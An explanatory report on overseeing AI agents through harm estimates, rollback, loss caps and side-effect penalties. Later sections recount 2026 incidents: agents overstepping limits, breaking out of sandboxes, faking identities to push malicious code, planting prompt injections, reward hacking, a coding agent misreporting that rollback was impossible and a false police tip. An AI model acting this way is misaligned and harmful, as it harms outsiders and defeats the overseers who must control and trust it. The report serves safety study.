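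Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability that it is true, given the data | Probability of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 50% | 0.045 |
| C | 1% | 100% | 0.01 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, about 5.6%, so a gate with a limit of 10% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead choose the theory with the largest product, which is B, and use its estimate of 50%, so the gate blocks the action. Always using the most pessimistic theory would be safer still, but then a far-fetched theory like C could block almost any action.

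The argument for this choice is that, as independent observations accumulate, the true theory eventually becomes more probable than any other. If another theory still has a larger product of probability and estimated harm, its estimate of harm must be higher than the true theory's. Either way, the gate's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

This works only if the true theory is among those considered, and the proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough. The observations must also be independent and come from an unchanging source, which is unlikely for an agent that keeps changing the systems it works on. Bengio and colleagues prove a second result without assuming either, but it holds only with some probability. They leave collecting the data about harm to future work, and they warn that an agent could seek out states in which harm goes unrecorded.

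*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI" to estimate the risk of harm from the actions of other AI systems, including powerful agents. A fixed limit on that risk can backfire in an emergency. If a car has a 60% chance of crashing when it does nothing and a 10% chance when it brakes, a 5% limit would prevent it from braking.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) measures how much a prediction would increase the risk of harm compared with withholding it. It states the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 1% to 2% is about 0.7. A gate that used the same measure to compare actions with doing nothing would allow the car to brake. The paper adds that where abstaining is risky, the threshold needs separate analysis, and an agent needs a conservative default action. That default is the same thing as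 the backup in Simplex.

### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. In the braking example, the world model is the car's equation of motion, the specification is that the car never reaches the wall, and the verifier checks a proof that full braking keeps h from falling.

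Some specifications are much easier to write than others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with devices such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder to specify, because whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything in the user's life.

They consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model adequately, even in principle. Their first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 95% over 50 steps, 61% over 500 and less than 1% over 5,000. The calculation is sound, but it leaves almost no guarantee for an agent on a long task.

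They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing for plans that allow correction along the way, because an agent could succeed by correcting errors as they arise, as a thermostat does, without an accurate model of what causes them. An agent also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful one.

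Their last reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is true, but some strategies assume much less than others. An engineer needs a model of the computer, but not of its users, to show that a sandbox blocks a network connection. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly propose specifying a set of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. The braking monitor treats the accelerator the same way. The system has to be more cautious as the set gets wider.

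### What the work of 2025 and 2026 has delivered

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA dropped plans to fund a team that would train specialized AI for the program. Dalrymple, the program's director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modeling and proof.

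By May 2026, the program had also changed its aims. Ammann, the program's new director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. An earlier US military program offers a good precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle was the human effort the proofs required, which AI can now reduce.

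Ammann still envisages using Simplex for some physical systems, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and a certificate for the behavior of all three together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the same architecture because realistic systems with learned components still can't be completely verified. These proposals do not yet provide a gatekeeper for an agent with general access to a company's software.

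Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check. An AI system could easily prove that a car with 40 m to spare can stop in time, but someone still has to find out how well its brakes work in the rain.

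## Can harm be limited by undoing actions or capping losses?

If a shop can restore yesterday's database, its owner doesn't need to approve every change an agent makes today. The owner can let the agent work, look at the result, and then keep it or restore the old version. Some actions can't be undone, and for those the owner can limit how much loss the agent can cause before someone stops it.

### Checking the result instead of the plan

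Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for overseeing AI agents by outcomes. It is hard to tell what a piece of code will do by reading it, but often easy to see whether it did what you wanted. They compare judging the result to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accept that the process may matter more for something like an audit report.

The GoEx software offers two ways to undo a change to a database. Under "versioning", it makes the change inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards together. The user sees the result before deciding whether to keep it. Under "reversal", the change takes effect at once, and a model writes a second command that should cancel it. GoEx first tests both commands on a small mock database. Versioning guarantees that the old data can be restored, but other users may have to wait while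 the transaction stays open. Reversal avoids the wait, but the model may get the second command wrong.

For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement". A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but refuse it access to a bank account. GoEx implements this with permissions, which limit the services an agent can reach but not how much it can lose through them.

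### Which actions can an owner undo?

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must have the right to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Common actions meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | What may remain |
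|---|---|---|
| File edit | Yes, from a saved copy or version history | Restoring the whole file erases later edits |
| Database change | Yes, until the transaction commits; after that, only from saved values or a backup | Restoring a backup loses newer entries |
| Payment | Sometimes, through a cancellation or refund | Fees and delays; some settlements are final |
| Message | No, but the sender can delete it or send a correction | Recipients may have read it and acted on it |
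| Disclosure of private data | No | Outsiders still know it |

A refund or a correction compensates for an action without restoring the earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a recovery system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It separates such "compensatable" actions from reversible ones. The system's rollback screen marks effects it can't reverse, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

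Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they labeled 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original label and 67 were more severe. People evidently disagree about what counts as undoing a change, for instance when the change also sends someone a notification.

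Undoing an agent's mistake is most useful soon after it happens, because a later undo can destroy newer work. In one experiment, an agent changed a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's change erased the colleague's edit in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work in all four, but when both had edited the same line, the merge left the file for a person to sort out.

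### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a software company, when it deleted his live database. This wiped out records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

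Lemkin could have recovered the database, but he didn't know he could rely on the restore feature, and he believed the agent that had just caused the damage. A test restore beforehand would have shown him that the feature worked, how long it took and how much recent data it lost. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised better rollback and separate databases for development and live use, according to SFist (2025). Separating the databases limits what the agent is permitted to do, so it would have prevented the deletion rather than repaired it.

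A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS and its backups in a single call. The hosting company, Railway, kept both on the same storage volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway later reported that it had recovered the data, and it added a delay before deletions take effect so that owners have time to notice and cancel them, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

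### A guarantee that repairs don't make things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses undo to guarantee that agents repairing a cloud system don't leave it worse off, as measured by a severity score. The score is a weighted sum of the system's active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. The agent records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and compares the scores from before and after. It keeps the changes if the score has not risen. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state.

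Each attempt ends either back at its starting point or with a severity score no higher than the one it started with, so severity between attempts never exceeds its original level, however many attempts the agent makes. Like the Simplex proof, this one doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its commands.

One example is an upgrade that takes a service offline, installs a new version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A rule that judged each command by its immediate effect would have blocked the first command. If the agent installs a faulty version, severity goes from 15 to 24 to 30, and STRATUS returns the system to 15. But the guarantee covers only the states between attempts, and customers who tried to use the service while severity was at 30 would have noticed the outage.

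The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS rejects actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult for data inside applications and interactions with outside services.

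They tested STRATUS on 13 simulated failures, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Extra attempts helped little when each one started from the mess left by the previous one. In this test, undo made the agent both safer and more useful, whereas most restrictions in earlier sections reduced how much work an agent completed. The sample is small, though, and simulated failures can be too easy to fix. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on restarting failed components, which worked only because the simulated faults didn't survive a restart.

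### When some of the steps are final

Many tasks include both steps an agent can reverse and steps it can't. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel, a flight and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel and car but can't recall the email. The Atomix system makes the bookings immediately and holds the email until all the steps can commit together.

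The researchers tested each method in 500 trials where an email should not have gone out. Canceling steps afterwards let 80% of the emails go out, and restoring a saved checkpoint let 40% go out. Atomix stopped all of them. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email as reversible, 60% went out, so the guarantee depends on correct labels. And if a task ends with two emails and the second fails to send, the first has already gone out.

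*Cordon* (2026) holds back all outside effects until it has validated the whole task, which is a problem for an agent that needs a reply to its first email before it can plan the next step. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar cycle to data analysis. Its agent keeps a step only after validating it, and otherwise removes the attempt from its files and memory. The agent performed 10.6% better than leading alternatives. The validation relies partly on a model's confidence in its own decisions, so a confident mistake could still pass.

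Recovery is also difficult when nobody knows whether an action happened. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such failures with two small open models. The models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can recognize a repeat. On the three tasks where the server supported such keys, the agents always recovered without duplicates.

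### Capping the total loss

When an owner can't undo a mistake, the loss depends on how quickly someone notices it:

exposure = errors per minute × cost per error × minutes to detection.

If a shop's agent issues ten wrong refunds a minute at $50 each, and a manager notices after 30 minutes, the shop loses 10 × $50 × 30 = $15,000. An agent ten times as fast would lose the shop $150,000 in the same half hour.

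A cap limits the loss however fast the agent acts and whether or not anyone notices the fault. Suppose legitimate refunds run at $50 a minute and the payment system stops all refunds once they reach $5,000 in an hour. With the fault, refunds run at $550 a minute, so the system stops them after about nine minutes, and the shop loses roughly $4,500. A faster agent would reach the cap sooner, but the loss in that hour still couldn't exceed $5,000. The drawback is that honest customers then have to wait until the next hour for their refunds.

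Slow losses can stay under an hourly cap indefinitely. If the agent wrongly refunded only $30 a minute, total refunds would be $4,800 an hour, under the cap, but the shop would lose $43,200 a day. A daily or monthly cap would catch this. The cap also has to cover all agents together, since 20 agents with separate $5,000 caps could lose $100,000 an hour. The system has to update the total before each payment. If it added up refunds only every ten minutes, the faster agent could pay out $50,000 before the first count.

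### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

US regulators required limits like these for automated trading before its best-known failure. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to have controls on the risks of sending orders to the market. The failure came on August 1, 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million.

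The SEC (2013) traced the loss to an old, unused function in Knight's order router, the program that sends orders to the market. Knight had broken the function in 2005 by moving some code, and a botched software update in 2012 triggered it. The function couldn't detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The router sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

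The rule didn't prevent this because it required Knight to build controls, and those controls didn't work as a cap. Knight had set capital thresholds for the firm, but nothing stopped orders that exceeded them. The account that received the trades wasn't linked to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how orders kept going out while staff looked for the fault. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

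Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. The router sent about 1,500 orders a second on average, so even if a check had allowed 1,000 outgoing orders for each customer order, the router would have reached the limit in under two and a half minutes. Knight could have written this check without knowing about the old function.

The SEC found that Knight's review of its controls mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, and that Knight gave too little consideration to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Fourteen months after the loss, the SEC announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement of the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably added little to the firm's own reasons for caution.

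### Penalties for side effects

A cap requires someone to decide in advance which loss to count. Researchers have tried to avoid this by penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole.

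Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), considers goals instead of states. In a simple form, the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the task's reward for taking action a in state s, and Qᵢ measures how well the agent could then pursue the i-th of n other goals, which the designers can choose at random. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

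Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a short route that breaks a vase and 9 for a longer route that changes nothing else. Breaking the vase makes one of four other goals impossible. Each of those goals is worth 5 points, so the average change across the four is 5/4 = 1.25. With λ = 1, the short route is worth 10 − 1.25 = 8.75, and the robot takes the longer one. With λ = 0.5, the short route is worth about 9.4, and the robot breaks the vase.

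The results also depend on what the penalty compares the world with. If it uses the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from making irreversible changes, such as eating their lunch. The 2018 paper therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, even when the gain comes from building a useful tool. Neither method detects a delayed harm unless the agent's model of the world predicts it. A leak of customer data might incur no penalty, because the agent could still do everything it could do before.

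*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, set on a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. It described both methods as unready for large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to this test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The method needed only one random goal for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treated the problem as acting before the full goal is known, which gives an agent a reason to keep its options open. These experiments used simulated worlds with clear rules. An agent with access to a company's email and databases would have to estimate how each tool call affects its later options, which requires much of the world model that nobody has yet built.

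### Harm outside the count

An automatic undo or cap responds only to what someone measures. STRATUS would keep a repair that exposed customer records to the internet, because the exposure raises none of the three numbers in its severity score. A cap on refunds likewise doesn't count customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.

Measurement can also come too late. STRATUS checks a repair soon after the last command, so it would keep a repair that slowly fills a server's memory and crashes the server the next day. If an agent leaks card numbers, the shop may learn of it only when customers dispute charges weeks later. By then the agent may have leaked many more, and a daily cap on losses would have reset each night with no losses recorded. An owner can instead limit something that is visible immediately, such as how many customer records the agent may read in a day, but this also restricts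 harmless work.

Losses to outsiders may never appear in the owner's accounts. The $460 million Knight lost did not include losses to others, although the SEC said the incident disrupted the markets. A limit on an agent's spending would also not cover damage to another company's systems, which agents caused several times in 2026. To include such harm in a cap, the owner needs a way to learn about it and a reason to count it.

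## What happened when capable agents had broad permissions and hard tasks?

In July 2026, an agent in a British government security test invented several people and used them to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code. The testers had isolated the agent from their own systems but set no specific limits on what it could do on the internet. That same month, agents at OpenAI broke out of an environment meant to keep them offline.

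### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organization that tests frontier models, partly to learn whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. It often uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test comparing a new range with an existing one. The institute ran seven models on the ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and used virtual machines to separate the agents from the rest of its systems.

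AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber behavior.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts nine of those runs down to its model Mythos 5:

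| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to push a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Elsewhere, it tried to plant prompt injections for other AI systems to pick up.

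Agents in separate runs also began to help each other. One left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behavior had started on July 25, so almost all of the exposure happened before the team noticed the problem.

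### What AISI had specified, and what it hadn't

The agents stayed isolated from AISI's systems, as AISI had required. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, so the incident doesn't show how well the sandbox would have withstood an attempt.

AISI had not specified how the agents could use the internet or what effects on outsiders were acceptable. It also hadn't told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI intended the agents to download tools, but it allowed them to use the whole internet, where they could also act through any stranger they persuaded to help.

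A list of approved addresses, like the one in Claude Code's sandbox, would not have closed this gap by itself, because GitHub hosts both many tools that a security tester might legitimately need and the accounts and projects that the agents misused. The limit would have to let agents download files but not post anything. That would also have stopped them from leaving messages for one another on GitHub, but it would make the test less realistic, since human attackers face no such limit.

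Telling the agents not to target real people might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, studied the model's reasoning and asked it about the scope of the evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, although less prominently.

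An agent told to leave real people alone must judge who is real, and Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that people weren't, which let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads "these accounts are part of the simulation" might dismiss a real attack. A network limit that blocks posting works the same way whether or not the agent believes the people are real.

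A human reviewer stopped the attack on the open-source project by refusing to approve the code. Another member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Anthropic's testers did much worse at the same kind of check, approving most of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions, possibly because maintainers review code from strangers and have reason to be suspicious, while the testers were reviewing an assistant they had asked for help. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

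AISI has since changed how it runs these tests. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default on its cyber ranges. The institute is also building finer network controls and introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. In October, AISI (2026) set the standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

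### Isolation that failed at OpenAI

OpenAI had specified much more than AISI had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which agents ran in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access, and agents with different tasks were meant to work separately. The sandboxes had one opening, a shared internal service from which agents could install software. That service could connect to the internet to fetch packages.

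This is a path from the agent to the internet on an access map like the one for the coding agent. OpenAI relied on the service to supply only packages, but the service had flaws nobody knew about. The agents found them, exchanged messages across supposedly separate tasks and reached the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents were largely looking for answers to their test, a form of reward hacking.

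OpenAI had earlier chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. They blocked the route they had identified, and OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By July 8, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

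Closing a known route works like an action rule, since it stops one method but leaves the agent free to look for others. OpenAI wanted to prevent test agents from reaching the internet by any route. Its new network controls come closer to enforcing that because they are designed to keep an agent offline even if it compromises one service.

Some agents saw the messages and refused to take part, calling the activity unethical. This offered little protection, because the others could carry on without them. If each agent had a 99% chance of refusing to attack another company, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one in a group of 500 would go ahead would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. In practice, the agents influenced one another. One had doubts about an unauthorized step but dropped them when another agent posted "GO".

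The tests also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. In the example, a hundredfold reduction would lower each agent's chance of attacking from 1% to 0.01% and the group's from 99% to about 5%. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic for an attack that looks different.

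Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise describes agents using an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days.

### Tasks that no model had solved

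Both organizations think that very hard tasks contributed to what happened. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

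Difficulty may not explain all of that difference. An agent that is stuck keeps running, so it has more time to come across the messages than one that solves its task and stops. The agents that drove the incident also used unusually large amounts of reasoning. To separate these causes, someone would have to give agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, with equal time for both.

In some of AISI's runs, misconfigured instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

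A simple model shows how an impossible task can bring out behavior that nobody sees otherwise. Suppose an agent knows ten acceptable approaches and tries an unacceptable one only after all ten have failed:

| Chance that each acceptable approach works | Chance that the agent turns to an unacceptable one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% |

This agent always prefers to stay within bounds, and an overseer who tested it on easy tasks would rarely see it go outside them. A more capable agent would solve more tasks by acceptable means, but when no acceptable means worked, it would also have more unacceptable ones available.

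An agent that could stop after ten failures would avoid the problem, but in the middle row it would give up on 60% of its tasks, including some that it could have solved with more attempts. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards agents for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. AISI has added checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. A company that assigns ordinary work has a harder job, because it often can't know in advance whether the work is possible.

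### A list of forbidden actions at Anthropic

Agents can also go beyond what their overseer intended on easy tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, bypassed limits on its own web tool, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behavior much less serious than in its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

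Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the police a made-up tip about having seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but left the model free to submit other forms. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

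Whoever wrote those instructions tried to list the harmful things an agent might do on a web page, but didn't think of this one. They presumably wanted the test to affect no one outside Anthropic. A tool that could read pages but not submit anything would have come much closer to enforcing that, although the agent could then have practiced only reading tasks.

Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. While the restriction lasts, Anthropic doesn't have to predict what a model might do on a website, but it can't run evaluations that need the live web.

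### How the cases compare

Anthropic had already reported four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by a partner. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The overseers in all these cases had specified quite different things:

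| Case | What the overseer specified | What held | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Isolation from AISI's systems, with open internet access | The isolation, which no agent tried to break | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | No internet access, and no contact between agents on separate tasks | Neither limit | OpenAI's research systems, Hugging Face and a customer of another cloud company |
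| Anthropic, four cybersecurity tests | A simulation without internet access | Not the isolation, because of a configuration error | Outside organizations whose systems the models entered |
| Anthropic, police tip | A list of forbidden actions on websites | The list, which didn't cover submitting forms | A police department |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped different failures together. But he thought AISI's test and the earlier ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all lacked monitoring. Monitoring would probably have helped most at AISI and OpenAI, where the agents worked for days and staff had time to step in. The police tip took a single submission, so an alert alone would have come too late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a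 classifier the company has since built that can block a call before it runs. If the classifier detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to probe or escape a test environment, it also ends the task and alerts a person.

Experts disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the models themselves. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, emphasized that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorized routes, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

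AISI's numbers partly support both of them. All seven models ran under the same permissive conditions, yet one caused nearly all the trouble, so the conditions can't be the whole explanation. But Mythos 5 stayed within scope in 34 of its 43 runs, and it could not have contacted any maintainers without the internet access AISI gave it. The police tip fits Mitchell's account less well, since nobody had asked that agent to hack anything.

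### Why these cases don't give a rate

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs at AISI, but that figure can't be applied to ordinary use because AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have, and the task was to attack a network. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the figure is unreliable even as a rate for this test. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic also considers misbehavior like that in its four cybersecurity incidents unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack.

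Milder overreach does happen in ordinary work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR believes that most of the 24 cases drawn from public documents occurred during real use. The list doesn't provide a rate either, since METR selected the cases and has no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Companies may also have missed or not reported more serious cases. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

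None of this shows how well a full set of safeguards would hold against an agent trying to defeat them. Researchers study that with control evaluations, in which they have a model attack the safeguards and measure how much harm it can still cause and how much useful work the safeguards allow.

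## Does judging agents by results lead them to game the measure?

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were mostly looking for answers to their test. A correct answer would have scored the same whether an agent worked it out or stole it. This points to a common objection to overseeing agents by outcomes, which is that an agent may learn to fake the result if only the result counts. The objection is much stronger when the overseer uses outcomes as a reward than as a limit.

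### Rewards and bounds

An outcome bound, such as the shop's limit of 1% of sales on unjustified refunds, only rules out bad results. An agent at 0.9% and an agent at 0.2% both comply, and neither gains anything from a lower figure. A reward, by contrast, is a score that training pushes an agent to raise. An agent rewarded for lowering this figure has a reason to go from 0.2% to zero, and the easiest way to get there is to refuse even customers with valid claims.

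In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earns high rewards more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup for coding models. The model gets a copy of a software project and a description of a bug, and it earns a reward if its repair passes a hidden set of tests. Developers can run this on a huge scale because no person has to judge the work.

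### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording that Marilyn Strathern popularized: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Suppose the shop rewards its agent for high customer ratings, as a stand-in for good service:

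- **Regressional:** Ratings also depend on the customer's mood, so the best-rated conversations are partly just the ones with cheerful customers.
- **Extremal:** Generosity and good service normally go together, but an agent that pushes ratings to the maximum refunds everyone.
- **Causal:** Easy cases get both quick replies and high ratings, so rushing the hard cases doesn't improve service.
- **Adversarial:** The agent manipulates the measure, for instance by asking only satisfied customers for a rating.

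*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says adversarial gaming was unlikely to appear in its experiments because the models weren't powerful enough to attempt it.

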